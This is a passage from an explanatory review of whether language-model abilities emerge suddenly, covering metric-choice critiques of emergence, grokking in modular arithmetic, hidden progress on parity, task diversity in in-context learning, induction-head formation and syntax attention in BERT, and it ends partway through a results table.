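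Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that one step in deriving their mathematical model is a rough approximation, and that errors are not really independent, as the model assumes. For example, one forgotten carry can make several digits wrong at once. When errors cluster like this, more answers are completely right than p^k predicts, so the true curve can be less steep.

A more important assumption is that the loss on the task falls smoothly. Scaling laws do not guarantee this, because they describe only the average loss over all text. ReFORM Reading Group's *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2026), a set of slides from Stanford about the paper, makes the similar point that the argument needs an underlying scaling law. The formula therefore shows that smooth improvement can look like a jump, but data are needed to check whether it did on a particular task.

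### Marking GPT-3's sums again

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on the four GPT-3 models that OpenAI then offered to the public, which had 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit numbers, with two solved examples in the input. When only exact answers counted, the largest model scored much higher than the others on the longer answers.

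The researchers then marked the same answers by token edit distance, which is the number of tokens someone would have to insert, delete or replace to correct an answer. By this measure, performance improved gradually with model size. They also generated more test problems and found that even the smallest model got answers exactly right more often than chance. Accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as p^k predicts.

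Berti and colleagues are not convinced, because some of the new curves are irregular and Schaeffer's group compared them with the formula by eye, without error bounds or statistical tests. They also doubt that edit distance measures skill at arithmetic. If each digit is a token, an answer of 2724 to the sum 4237 + 5487 is only one correction away from the right answer, 9724, but it is wrong by 7,000. Finally, the graph that shows small models doing better than chance has a logarithmic scale, which makes a rise from under 10 per cent to nearly 100 per cent look modest.

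The complaint about the logarithmic scale is only partly fair. Schaeffer and colleagues claim that the large rise in exact-answer accuracy follows from steady improvement on single tokens, and the geometric decline in accuracy with answer length is evidence for this. The small number of models is a bigger weakness. The largest had 26 times as many parameters as the next, so the curve between them could be either smooth or stepped.

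### Which BIG-bench measures show jumps

For other model families, Schaeffer and colleagues had to rely mostly on published scores. They reasoned that if a jump reflects a real change in a model, it should appear under any sensible measure of the task. They used an "emergence score" from the BIG-bench researchers. Leaving aside its sign, which shows whether performance went up or down with size, the formula is

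emergence score = (highest result − lowest result) / √(median of the squared steps)

where a step is the change from one model size to the next. The score is high when the total change is large but a typical step is small. Of the 39 measures that BIG-bench tasks preferred, at most five showed possible emergence. In a separate list of abilities that Jason Wei had labelled by hand, more than 92 per cent of the cases came from just two measures. One was the multiple-choice grade, and the other was exact string match, which requires the output to be identical to the expected answer.

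These counts depend on the threshold the researchers set for emergence. According to Berti and colleagues, Schaeffer's group required an emergence score above 100. Many people would see a jump in results of 5, 10, 20 and 90 per cent from four models, but these results score only 8.5, which is the total change of 85 points divided by the median step of 10. The figure of 92 per cent also depends on how often tasks use each measure, since a measure used in more tasks has more chances to produce a jump.

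Chance may also explain some of the cases. Schaeffer and colleagues count at least 220 tasks in BIG-bench, with about 40 metrics and ten model families. That makes about 88,000 combinations, and a few would appear to show sudden jumps even if all the real trends were smooth.

Because LaMDA's individual answers were available, Schaeffer and colleagues could rescore them with the Brier score instead of the multiple-choice grade. Tasks that had shown jumps under the multiple-choice grade no longer did. This is the most direct test in their BIG-bench analysis, but it covers only three tasks by the count of Berti and colleagues, who say that one of them, which used Swahili proverbs, had not shown a jump in the first place.

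### Making vision networks jump

Schaeffer and colleagues also tried to create jumps on purpose. They chose image tasks because, as far as they knew, nobody had reported sudden abilities in vision models. In one experiment, they trained small networks of various sizes to compress and reconstruct photographs. The average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. They then devised a measure that counted only images with an error below a fixed cutoff. For some cutoffs, the ability to reconstruct images seemed to appear suddenly as network size increased.

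They got similar results with handwriting. Networks that classified single handwritten digits improved steadily with size, but the improvement looked sudden when a network scored a point only for getting, say, all five digits in a set right. A third experiment used transformers, the type of network behind language models, to classify sequences of characters from many alphabets. Again, accuracy rose steadily for single characters and abruptly for whole sequences.

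These experiments show that a choice of measure can produce a jump where the underlying improvement is smooth, but not that the jumps in language models arose the same way. The paper states that language models may still have emergent abilities. Schaeffer was blunter in an interview with Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, saying that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric".

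### Whole answers and hindsight

Even if a jump comes from all-or-nothing scoring, it may still matter to users. A program with one missing bracket may not run at all, and an invoice with one wrong digit shows the wrong total. The ReFORM slides question whether the abilities people care about are smooth functions of single-token probabilities. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the best measure depends on human preferences, and that people's judgements might have thresholds. On this view, a model that gets 59 per cent of sums right is useful in a way that a model that gets 3 per cent right is not, whatever their accuracy per token.

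Smoothness also does not guarantee predictability. To forecast exact-answer scores with the formula, a developer must estimate c and a for the task from small models. When answers are long, small errors in these estimates can greatly change the forecast. On answers of 100 tokens, a per-token accuracy of 0.99 gives a score of 37 per cent, while 0.999 gives 90 per cent. Schaeffer and colleagues worked with existing models, so they showed that the curves were smooth in retrospect but did not forecast the score of an untested model. Wei and colleagues had similarly noted that their own loss measurements did not enable them to predict the scale at which an ability would emerge.

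Schaeffer and colleagues advise forecasters to use continuous measures where possible and very large tests where not. The claim that emergent capabilities are unpredictable is now much weaker than it was in 2022, because scores of zero across a range of model sizes might only mean that the test was too coarse or too small to detect improvement.

### Jumps under smoother measures

If scoring alone explained the jumps, they should all disappear under a continuous measure. Berti and colleagues list several that reportedly did not, including jumps in French-to-English translation and in identifying chemical elements. The translation result is weak evidence because it uses BLEU, which scores an output by how many short runs of words it shares with a reference translation. BLEU gives partial credit but is not smooth. Schaeffer and colleagues show that a perfect three-word output can get zero because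 it contains no run of four words, and in their simulations the score drops sharply when the error rate per token rises from 5 to 10 per cent.

Du and colleagues (2024) provide better evidence. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, tested them on MMLU and a Chinese set of exam questions, and plotted the results against pretraining loss instead of model size. The jumps in performance remained when they used the Brier score or the probability of the correct option. Neither metric has a threshold, so the explanation Schaeffer's group gave for multiple-choice questions does not apply here.

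Gu and colleagues (2025) found sharp changes in how well models memorise facts under controlled conditions. They mixed invented biographies into a large collection of web text and varied both model size and the share of biographies. Below a critical share, a model memorised almost none of the facts, even after seeing each one thousands of times. There was a similar threshold for model size, and both thresholds were visible in the loss on held-out text, a continuous measure. Because the researchers controlled the data, they could rule out many of the differences that complicate comparisons between commercial models. But their result concerns the memorisation of facts, and skills such as arithmetic may or may not have similar thresholds.

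Together, these studies rule out the broadest version of the critique, that scoring explains every jump. They don't refute the critique's explanation of GPT-3's arithmetic, which none of them tested.

### Examples in the input

A different objection, from Lu and colleagues (2024), is that many separate abilities seem to emerge in large models because one ability, in-context learning, improves. They tested models from four families (GPT-3, T5, LLaMA and Falcon) on 22 tasks without giving any examples. Berti and colleagues report that the models did only slightly better than guessing on all but two tasks. The exceptions were a test of knowledge about Hinduism, which depends mainly on memory, and a test of grammar with nonsense words, which depends on knowledge of language rather than reasoning.

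The original GPT-3 results show how much examples in the prompt can matter. The largest model correctly removed punctuation inserted between the letters of a word 8 per cent of the time with no examples, 45 per cent with one and 67 per cent with a hundred. Its accuracy on four-digit addition was 4 per cent with no examples, 14 per cent with one and about 25 per cent with several. Someone who tested the model only with examples could easily overestimate how well it would perform without them.

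But examples do not explain everything. According to Brown and colleagues, the largest GPT-3 model did better at arithmetic with no examples than any smaller model did with them. The explanation also reduces the number of abilities that need explaining, but why in-context learning improves with size remains unexplained. Later results count against its conclusion about reasoning. Berti and colleagues note that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, reached 96 per cent on a set of primary-school maths problems, although such scores cannot separate the effect of size from that of post-training.

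For this reason, Zhao recommends testing a model with several examples, with no examples and with instructions alone, then comparing the results and treating the form of the input as part of the claim. The claim that a model can add would then mean that it can add when prompted in a particular way.

### Easy and hard questions

An average can also stay flat because changes on different questions cancel out. Wu and Lo found this on several multiple-choice tests after grouping questions by difficulty. As models grew, performance on the hard questions got worse and then improved. On the easy questions, it improved, got worse, and then improved again. The two trends offset each other among the smaller models, so the overall score barely changed until both were rising.

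Suppose a test is half easy and half hard, and four models of increasing size get 30, 36, 30 and 60 per cent of the easy questions right. If they get 24, 18, 24 and 40 per cent of the hard ones, their overall scores are 27, 27, 27 and 50 per cent. Anyone who saw only the overall scores would conclude that performance didn't change until the fourth model.

This explanation does not rely on all-or-nothing scoring, and it gives forecasters something to look for. It also describes a gradual change that is hard to foresee, because the smallest models show only a decline on the hard questions.

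### Thousands of models at once

Most of these studies used a handful of models. Sun and Wang (2025) instead analysed public test results for 1,186 models on six benchmarks and 4,569 models on six harder ones. Berti and colleagues report that none of the twelve benchmarks showed a sharp transition. Scores changed gradually with size, though they did not always rise, and gains became unreliable beyond about 7 billion parameters on the easier benchmarks and 84 billion on the harder ones.

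The result is useful for understanding how size and scores are related across the models people use, but less informative about whether scores within a particular family jump. As with repeated runs of one model, the average over many families can look smooth even if each improves suddenly. In a 2026 study separate from Zhao's *From Approximation to Emergence*, Zhao and colleagues trained many copies of the same network and found that, near the critical size, some succeeded and others failed, even under a continuous measure.

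By late 2026, there is little support for either of the original extreme positions. All-or-nothing scoring and small tests can make steady progress look like a sudden jump, and they probably account for much of the steepness in GPT-3's arithmetic scores. But some changes are sharp even under continuous measures, so a smooth average loss does not guarantee smooth progress on every task.

### Few models, different data and no view inside

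Researchers can attribute a jump in scores to model size only if the models differ in nothing else. *Measuring Emergent Capabilities of LLMs for Software Engineering* (2024) requires this for any claim of emergence. Comparisons between model families do not meet the requirement. PaLM and GPT-3, for example, had different training data, so size is only one possible reason when PaLM succeeds at a task GPT-3 failed. Even within a family, larger models usually receive more training computation, and the effects of size and computation are hard to separate.

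Other differences between models can easily outweigh size. *Scaling Trends for Multi-Hop Contextual Reasoning in Mid-Scale Language Models* (Steele and Katz, 2026) tested four models on problems that required combining facts from different parts of a set of documents. Working alone, LLaMA-3 with 8 billion parameters solved five of only 15 such problems (33 per cent), and the older LLaMA-2 with 13 billion solved one of 15 (7 per cent). Steele and Katz also fitted a curve with a threshold at about 50 billion parameters, but to do so they had to add a result for a 70-billion-parameter model from earlier literature. They call the estimate "highly speculative", and it rests on very few data points.

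Test scores are also weak evidence of how a model gets its answers. To check whether GPT-3 had memorised its sums, Brown and colleagues searched the training data for the 2,000 three-digit additions and 2,000 subtractions in their tests. They found 17 of the additions and two of the subtractions. They also noticed that the model often made mistakes such as failing to carry a one, which suggests that it was calculating. But they had searched for only two ways of writing each problem, and a network that fails to carry could be using any of several procedures. Identifying the procedure requires examining the network's weights and activations.

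## Small networks trained on problems with known solutions

Identifying the procedure behind an answer is very difficult in a model as large as GPT-3, so many researchers start with much smaller networks and problems that people already know how to solve. There, they can check every answer, compare the network's method with known methods and inspect every weight. Training also takes little enough compute that they can repeat it many times with different seeds or amounts of data. However, a small network may learn differently from a language model.

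### Grokking

Many toy problems use modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. For example, 9 + 5 = 2 modulo 12. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers on such operations and found that a network can begin to solve new problems long after it has memorised its training examples.

The best-known run by Power and colleagues used division modulo 97, where x / y is the number that gives x when multiplied by y. They trained a network with about 400,000 parameters on half of the 9,312 possible problems and tested it on the rest. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 5 comes after 4. It got almost all the training problems right in fewer than 1,000 steps. On the other half, it improved very little until step 100,000 and took close to a million steps to reach the same accuracy.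 The researchers called this delayed improvement grokking, after a word for deep understanding in a novel by Robert Heinlein.

Anyone who had stopped the run at step 50,000 would probably have concluded that the network could only memorise. The test loss would have supported that conclusion, because it rose between about step 100 and step 100,000 before it fell.

The delay depends strongly on the amount of data. In another task, the networks learned to combine rearrangements of five objects. When they trained on 25 to 30 per cent of the possible problems, removing one more percentage point increased the typical time to generalise by 40 to 50 per cent. At that rate, removing five points would make that time five to eight times longer. With much more data, training and test accuracy rose roughly together. For some operations, such as x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, the networks did not generalise in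 the time available, even when they trained on 95 per cent of the problems.

### Addition as rotation

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what a one-layer transformer had learned when it grokked addition modulo 113, by studying the trained network's weights and activations. The network trained on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible sums, using the whole training set at every step, and generalised after about 10,000 steps.

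The network first turns each number a into an angle, w × a, and represents it by its cosine and sine. Here w = 2πk / 113, and k is a whole number called the frequency. The next layers combine the two inputs using identities from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

Adding the angles handles the wrap-around, because a full turn leaves the sine and cosine unchanged. The network then scores every possible answer c as cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct. It does this for several frequencies w and adds the scores.

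The sum 5 + 4 modulo 7 shows how this works. At k = 1, each unit is a seventh of a turn, or 51.4 degrees, so 5 becomes 257.1 degrees and 4 becomes 205.7. Together they make 462.9 degrees, which is one full turn plus 102.9 degrees, the angle for 2. The first identity gives the same result from the cosines and sines: (−0.22)(−0.90) − (−0.97)(−0.43) = −0.22, the cosine of 102.9 degrees. The scores are then:

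| Possible answer | Score at k = 1 | Score at k = 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

A second frequency increases the lead of the correct answer from 0.38 to 1.60. Using several frequencies matters more with a larger modulus. Modulo 113, two wrong answers would score 0.998 at any single frequency, almost as much as the right one. The trained network relied on five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

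The evidence for this account is strong because Nanda and colleagues tested it by changing the network. Removing any of the five frequencies from the output scores increased the loss substantially, while removing everything except the five reduced it by 70 per cent. They also replaced 433 of the 512 units in the middle layer with simple formulas, each using the sines and cosines of a single frequency, and accuracy did not change.

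This is the kind of shorter description that Krakauer and colleagues ask for, since a few lines of trigonometry predict what roughly 226,000 weights do. But the method can't be predicted from the task alone. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), changing the training settings can lead a network to learn a different circuit for the same problem.

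### What changed before test accuracy did

Once they knew the method, Nanda and colleagues tracked it through the training run with two internal measures. The excluded loss is the loss on the training examples after removing the five frequencies, so it is low if the network relies on memorised answers and high if it relies on rotation. The restricted loss is the loss when only the five frequencies remain, which measures how well the rotation method works by itself. Together with the ordinary losses, these measures divide the run into three phases.

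| Phase | Steps | Training loss | Test loss | Excluded loss | Restricted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | Falls | Stays high | Falls | Stays high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Flat | Flat | Rises | Starts to fall |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Stays low | Drops suddenly | Levels off | Keeps falling |

The network therefore built most of the rotation circuit while its test performance barely changed. Test loss is continuous, so all-or-nothing scoring cannot explain its sudden drop. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) describes the memorised answers as noise that drowns out the general method until that method is strong enough to compete.

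Weight decay, which shrinks every weight at each step, probably drives the change. With the settings Nanda and colleagues used, each weight shrank by 0.1 per cent per step, so a weight that the gradient did not maintain would halve in about 700 steps. The rotation circuit solves the problem with smaller weights than memorisation needs. Once this circuit works, the network can lose the memorised answers without increasing its training loss.

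These measures explain the jump but could not have predicted it, because the researchers identified the five frequencies from the finished network. Nanda and colleagues say they cannot predict when the jump will happen. The measures are also specific to the task. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) found that one measure tracks progress well in modular addition, but that multiplication requires a different one.

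The timing is more predictable across many runs. Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, trained small networks on modular arithmetic with 384 combinations of settings and fitted a power law to the time at which they began to generalise. Doubling the data divided this time by about four, while doubling the network's width divided it by only 1.2. The formula accounts for 73 per cent of the variation, so it gives a rough forecast for a new run of the same kind, even when no one knows what circuit will form.

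### Hidden progress on parity

In grokking, the network does well on its training examples from early on. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, studied a problem where nothing seems to improve for most of training. The input is a list of n values, each +1 or −1, and the correct answer is the product of k of them, but the network isn't told which. With n = 50 and k = 3, there are 19,600 possible sets. A set with two correct values and one wrong one is no better than a random guess, because its product matches the answer only half the time.

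The researchers used new random lists at every step, so the networks could not succeed by memorising a fixed set of examples. In almost every type of network they tried, accuracy stayed near chance for a long time and then rose rapidly to 100%.

Two results suggest that training does not find the right set by random search. A random search would sometimes succeed early, but none of a million trials succeeded near the start. The time to success also depended mainly on the starting weights and much less on which random lists the network saw.

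Barak and colleagues instead show that the gradient can contain a small signal from the beginning, which slightly favours the relevant inputs. Training amplifies it gradually. Their simplest model makes this easy to calculate. Suppose there are 300 inputs in three blocks of 100, with one relevant input in each block. The network computes a weighted sum for each block and multiplies the three sums, and every weight starts at 1. On average, the gradient changes only the three relevant weights, and each grows at a rate equal to the product of the other two. Since all three have the same value w, this gives

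dw/dt = w², so w = 1 / (1 − t)

where t is training time in suitable units. The other 297 weights stay at 1 and act as noise.

| Time t | Each relevant weight | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50.0% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 50.2% |
| 0.8 | 5 | 53% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 66% |
| 0.95 | 20 | 94% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 100% |

By t = 0.5 the relevant weights have doubled, but accuracy has risen by only 0.2 percentage points. In more ordinary networks, Barak and colleagues measured the largest change in any weight since the start of training and found gradual progress while the loss was still flat. A flat loss is therefore weak evidence that a network is learning nothing. When the researchers limited the number of examples and reused them, the same problem produced grokking.

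### How many tasks a network has to see

Division, addition and parity each have one rule to learn, but a language model can also pick up a new task from examples in its input. The variety of its training tasks may determine whether it can. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) tested this on transformers in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*. Each task was a hidden list of eight weights. The input contained up to 16 examples, each with eight numbers and their weighted sum plus some noise. The network had to predict each sum from its eight numbers and the examples before it.

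The researchers varied the number of different training tasks and compared the network with two ideal strategies. The first assumes the current task is one of the training tasks and averages them according to how well each fits the examples. The second, ridge regression, estimates the weights from the examples alone, so it also works on new tasks.

A version with one weight shows the difference. Suppose the training tasks are "multiply by 1" and "multiply by 4", and the new task is "multiply by 2". The examples are 1 → 2 and 2 → 4. The first strategy settles on "multiply by 1" because it fits the examples better than "multiply by 4", so it predicts 3 for an input of 3. With the noise level Raventós and colleagues used, ridge regression estimates the weight as (1 × 2 + 2 × 4) / (1² + 2² + 0.25) ≈ 1.90. It therefore predicts 5.7, close to the correct answer of 6.

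With up to about 64 training tasks, the networks behaved like the first strategy, which relies on known tasks, and did poorly on new ones. With more tasks, they gradually came to resemble ridge regression. The researchers then gave the networks more examples of each task and found a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. Below it, the extra examples moved the networks towards the first strategy. Above it, they moved the networks towards ridge regression, even though the first strategy would have achieved a lower training loss.

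In every experiment, performance changed smoothly with the number of tasks, so "threshold" does not mean a sudden jump. The researchers infer that the change would become sharp with unlimited examples per task. The threshold matters for forecasting because the effect of more training data reverses there. Someone who had seen only results below it would expect more data to make the network worse at new tasks.

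Adding layers or width to small transformers raised the threshold, so larger networks needed more variety before they learned the general method. Weight decay lowered the threshold. Below it, small networks first approached ridge regression and then moved away from it as training continued, which is the reverse of grokking. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) also studies this "transient generalization".

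Later experiments support the main result. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) found the same change from memorising to generalising in several settings, including a task about drawing balls from urns. The range of the training tasks also matters, as well as their number. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025), each task is a direction in space, and the training tasks cover only the directions within a certain angle of a central one. Once that angle reached about 120 degrees, networks could also solve tasks from the opposite side, which were absent from training.

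Raventós and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how to divide a collection of text into tasks or count them, so their threshold cannot be converted into a number for language models. The threshold does suggest that adding more text of the same kind may have a different effect from adding more varied text.

### Repeated data and strong regularisation

One objection is that language models do not train like this. In the run that Nanda and colleagues analysed, the network saw the same 3,800 or so sums 40,000 times, whereas pretraining typically goes through a vast collection of text about once. Nanda's group also found that their networks did not grok without weight decay or some other regularisation, which is any method that discourages a network from fitting its training data too closely. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) reports that grokking occurs only in a narrow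 range of weight decay, and that either too much or too little prevents generalisation.

The objection is weaker for weight decay than for repetition. Power and colleagues used no weight decay in their million-step run, and *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) gives a solvable model in which grokking occurs without it. Grokking also occurs outside arithmetic. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced it in image, language and molecule tasks in *Omnigrok*, and also removed it from arithmetic tasks. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023) found it even in linear regression in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*.

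But more training does not always turn memorisation into understanding. *Too Big to Think* (2025) describes small transformers that kept scoring zero on a held-out arithmetic problem despite prolonged training. In *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026), networks grokked and then, much later, lost a substantial part of their test accuracy.

The objection applies only partly to the other two sets of experiments. Barak and colleagues drew new data at every step in their main parity experiments, and Raventós and colleagues drew new examples for every input, although the tasks themselves were repeated thousands of times. Hidden progress therefore does not require a small, repeated dataset. Researchers have to test language models directly to find out whether delayed generalisation occurs in them.

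### Searches for grokking in pretraining

Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, looked for grokking in ten checkpoints of OLMoE, an open language model with seven billion parameters that was trained in nearly a single pass over its data. Lv and colleagues had earlier studied a much smaller model and argued that models learn to copy text in a grokking-like way as attention heads called induction heads form. Li and colleagues counted a training text as memorised once its loss became low and stayed low. They then compared when texts were memorised with the model's scores on questions about mathematics, code, common sense and science.

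Li and colleagues found that different training texts reached a low loss at different times, and that there was no single moment when the whole model grokked. When they matched groups of training texts with similar test questions, accuracy on the questions rose only after the loss on the texts had levelled off. They call this local grokking. The delay was longer for texts that the model memorised later.

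The way they chose the questions weakens this result. They focused on questions that the model always answered correctly from some checkpoint onward, and grouped them by that checkpoint, so each group's accuracy was bound to rise at about that point. It is also unclear what "memorised" means here, because in single-pass training the loss on a text can become low before the model has seen it.

Li and colleagues also looked inside OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model. Each of its layers contains many alternative blocks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. After the loss had levelled off, similar texts increasingly passed through the same experts. The difference between their routes correlated strongly with test accuracy (−0.93 to −0.98), while the correlations for training loss were weaker and inconsistent. But these correlations come from ten checkpoints at most, and any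 two quantities that change steadily during training will correlate strongly, so they do not establish that shared routes caused the improvement in accuracy.

Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, criticise the OLMoE study for fine-tuning each checkpoint before testing it, which makes it hard to tell what pretraining alone had achieved. They trained their own models, with 35 to 130 million parameters, on web text for 2,000 steps. They tested whether the models gave a higher probability to the grammatical sentence in pairs such as "Raymond is selling this sketch" and "Raymond is selling this sketches". They split the pairs by whether the key phrase, here "this sketch" or "this sketches", had appeared word for word in the training text.

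In five types of grammar problem, the models reached 80 per cent accuracy on the familiar phrases 100 to 900 steps before they reached it on the unfamiliar ones. Dividing the pairs at random rarely produced such long delays. The difference in log-probability between the two sentences, a continuous measure, generally improved over the same period as accuracy.

This is better evidence of delayed generalisation, but the effect is much milder than the thousandfold delay that Power and colleagues saw. The five types came from 67, most of which the researchers excluded because the models learned them too early or too late or because the method did not suit them. A sixth suitable type showed no delay. Familiar phrases may also contain more common words, which could make them easier whether or not the model had seen the exact phrase. Random division does not rule this out.

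The models had probably seen the same grammatical rules in other sentences, so the delay was in applying those rules to new words. Their training loss fell smoothly throughout and did not show when performance on each type of grammar problem would improve.

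## Language models observed during training and across repeated runs

Muckatira and colleagues could see this delay only because they tested their models many times during training. Other researchers have examined checkpoints of larger language models to learn what changes inside a network when an ability appears. A few have also repeated whole training runs with different random seeds, which shows how much the result depends on chance. Many of these studies use the Pythia models, which range from 14 million to 12 billion parameters and were all trained on the same 300-billion-token collection of text. The developers released 154 checkpoints for each model.

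### How an induction head completes a pattern

The best-studied internal change of this kind is the formation of induction heads. If B came after A earlier in a text and A has just appeared again, an induction head makes B more probable as the next token. For example, if each word is one token, it makes "Dursley" more probable after "Mrs Dursley met Mrs". *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes how two attention heads in successive layers do this together.

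1. In the earlier layer, a "previous-token head" copies information about each token to the position after it. The position of "Dursley" now also holds the information that the token before it was "Mrs".
2. In the later layer, the induction head computes a query from the current token, the second "Mrs". This query matches any key that contains "the token before was Mrs".
3. Only the position of "Dursley" has such a key, so the head puts most of its attention there.
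4. The head copies "Dursley" to the current position, which raises its probability as the next token.

Without the first step, the key at "Dursley" would depend only on "Dursley", and the query would not match it. An ordinary transformer therefore needs at least two layers to form an induction head, unless it has a single enormous layer.

The circuit works for any tokens, including pairs that never occurred in training, so researchers can detect it using random sequences. They show a model the same sequence twice and measure how much attention each head gives, during the repeat, to the token that followed the current one the first time. The average is the head's prefix-matching score. Induction heads can also make predictions worse. Olsson and colleagues tested their models on the opening of *Harry Potter*, where "Mrs Dursley" appears twice before the first "Mrs Potter". Once induction heads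 had formed, the models assigned "Potter" a lower probability because they predicted "Dursley" again.

### A bump in the loss

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training. They measured in-context learning as the drop in loss from the 50th token of a text to the 500th. This measure includes any benefit from earlier text, not only the ability to pick up a task from a few examples.

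In models with more than one layer, the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens rose abruptly from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 as training went from roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. At 0.4, the typical probability of the correct token is about 1.5 times as high at the 500th token as at the 50th. For large models, this window came only 1 to 2 per cent of the way through training. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the loss curve showed a small bump, where it briefly fell more steeply than before or after. Because the bump is visible in the overall loss, the change must affect many tokens. One-layer models showed none of these changes.

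The main evidence for large models is that the two changes coincide, which is correlational. Something else could have caused both changes. For instance, the models may have been learning at that point to combine the outputs of different layers, which would help induction heads and many other circuits. The large models also had only about 15 checkpoints, so changes that happened at different times could appear simultaneous.

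Two experiments provide causal evidence. In one, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that each head could mix the key of a token with the key of the token before it:

new key at position j = s × (key at j) + (1 − s) × (key at j − 1)

Each head has its own value of s, a number between 0 and 1 that is learned during training. The mixture does the job of the previous-token head, so one layer is enough for induction. With this change, one-layer models developed the in-context learning they otherwise lacked, and deeper models developed it earlier. The effect was clearest in small models. In the other experiment, the researchers removed individual heads from trained models. In small models made only of attention layers, almost all in-context learning depended on the induction heads. The result was less conclusive for small models of the usual design, and the researchers did not test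 the largest models this way.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on how neural networks work internally, that the architectural experiment tests whether the circuit's formation brings about the ability, because it changes when the circuit can form. Removing a head from a finished model would show only that the model relies on it at that moment.

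### What else drives in-context learning

Later work narrows the claim that induction heads account for most in-context learning. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) compares them with function vector heads, whose output represents the task that the examples demonstrate. Disabling function vector heads impaired learning tasks from examples more than disabling induction heads did. This need not contradict Olsson's group, who measured the benefit of earlier text in general. Some induction heads also turn into function vector heads as training continues.

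In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found that language models have some attention heads that copy single tokens and others that copy whole words or concepts. When the researchers disabled the token-level heads, models paraphrased text that they would otherwise have repeated word for word.

The loss can change suddenly even when individual attention heads develop gradually. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) describes small networks that chose at random between two labels for a long time, then rapidly reached 99.99 per cent accuracy as induction circuits formed. According to Barez and colleagues, many of the heads in that study developed gradually, and their combined effect produced the jump.

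### Predictable timing, unpredictable location

The moment when induction heads form is surprisingly easy to calculate. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained models with different settings and fitted this formula:

N = e^13.26 × B^0.63 × C^0.38

N is the number of training tokens before induction heads start to form, B is the number of sequences in a batch, and C is the number of tokens in each sequence. With 1,024-token sequences, the formula gives about 46 million tokens for a batch of 16 and 170 million for a batch of 128. With the larger batch, induction heads start to form after more text but fewer updates, about 1,300 instead of 2,800.

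Model size made no significant difference, and the predictions correlated with the observed timing at r = 0.986. Results were similar across three seeds in each of six settings. The researchers trained models of up to 350 million parameters and used existing Pythia models of up to about seven billion, so the formula may not hold for much larger ones. Induction heads never formed when training sequences were 16 tokens or shorter, probably because they contain too few repeated pairs of tokens.

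Induction heads can form in different places when the same model is trained more than once. *What Survives the Reset* (2026) compares three runs of a model with 144 attention heads. Induction heads appeared in 12 places across the runs, and none was common to all three. When the runs instead started from the main body of a network already trained on English text, the heads appeared in only four places, three of which were shared.

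The same ability can come from a different attention pattern. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) reports attempts to prevent induction heads from forming. Some models trained with a penalty on the usual attention pattern still learned to repeat random sequences by reading the information from neighbouring positions. Resetting the weights of induction heads during training produced more induction heads than a normal run did. A forecast that a model will learn to copy can therefore be right without identifying which heads will do the copying or exactly how.

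### Syntax in a masked language model

In a second case, involving grammar, an internal change also comes just before an ability. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, studied BERT, a masked language model, which fills in missing words using the text on both sides rather than predicting the next token. In fully trained BERT models, some attention heads specialise in grammatical relations. When "nests" is missing from "builds ugly nests", for example, one head might attend to the adjective "ugly" and another to the verb "builds".

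Chen and colleagues measured how often an attention head picked out the word to which another word is grammatically connected. They also tested whether the model scored correct sentences higher than similar incorrect ones. In all three training runs, each with a different random seed, the loss fell steeply between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps. The attention pattern appeared abruptly at the start of this drop, and scores on the grammar test began rising sharply soon after. The jumps were still present when the researchers used continuous measures.

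To test whether the ability depended on the pattern, the researchers added a term to the training loss:

new loss = ordinary loss + λ × (attention between grammatically connected words)

A positive λ penalises the pattern, and a negative λ rewards it. The ordinary loss leaves out the added term. The table gives averages over three seeds after 100,000 steps.

| Training | Ordinary loss | Grammar test | Other language tasks |
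|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
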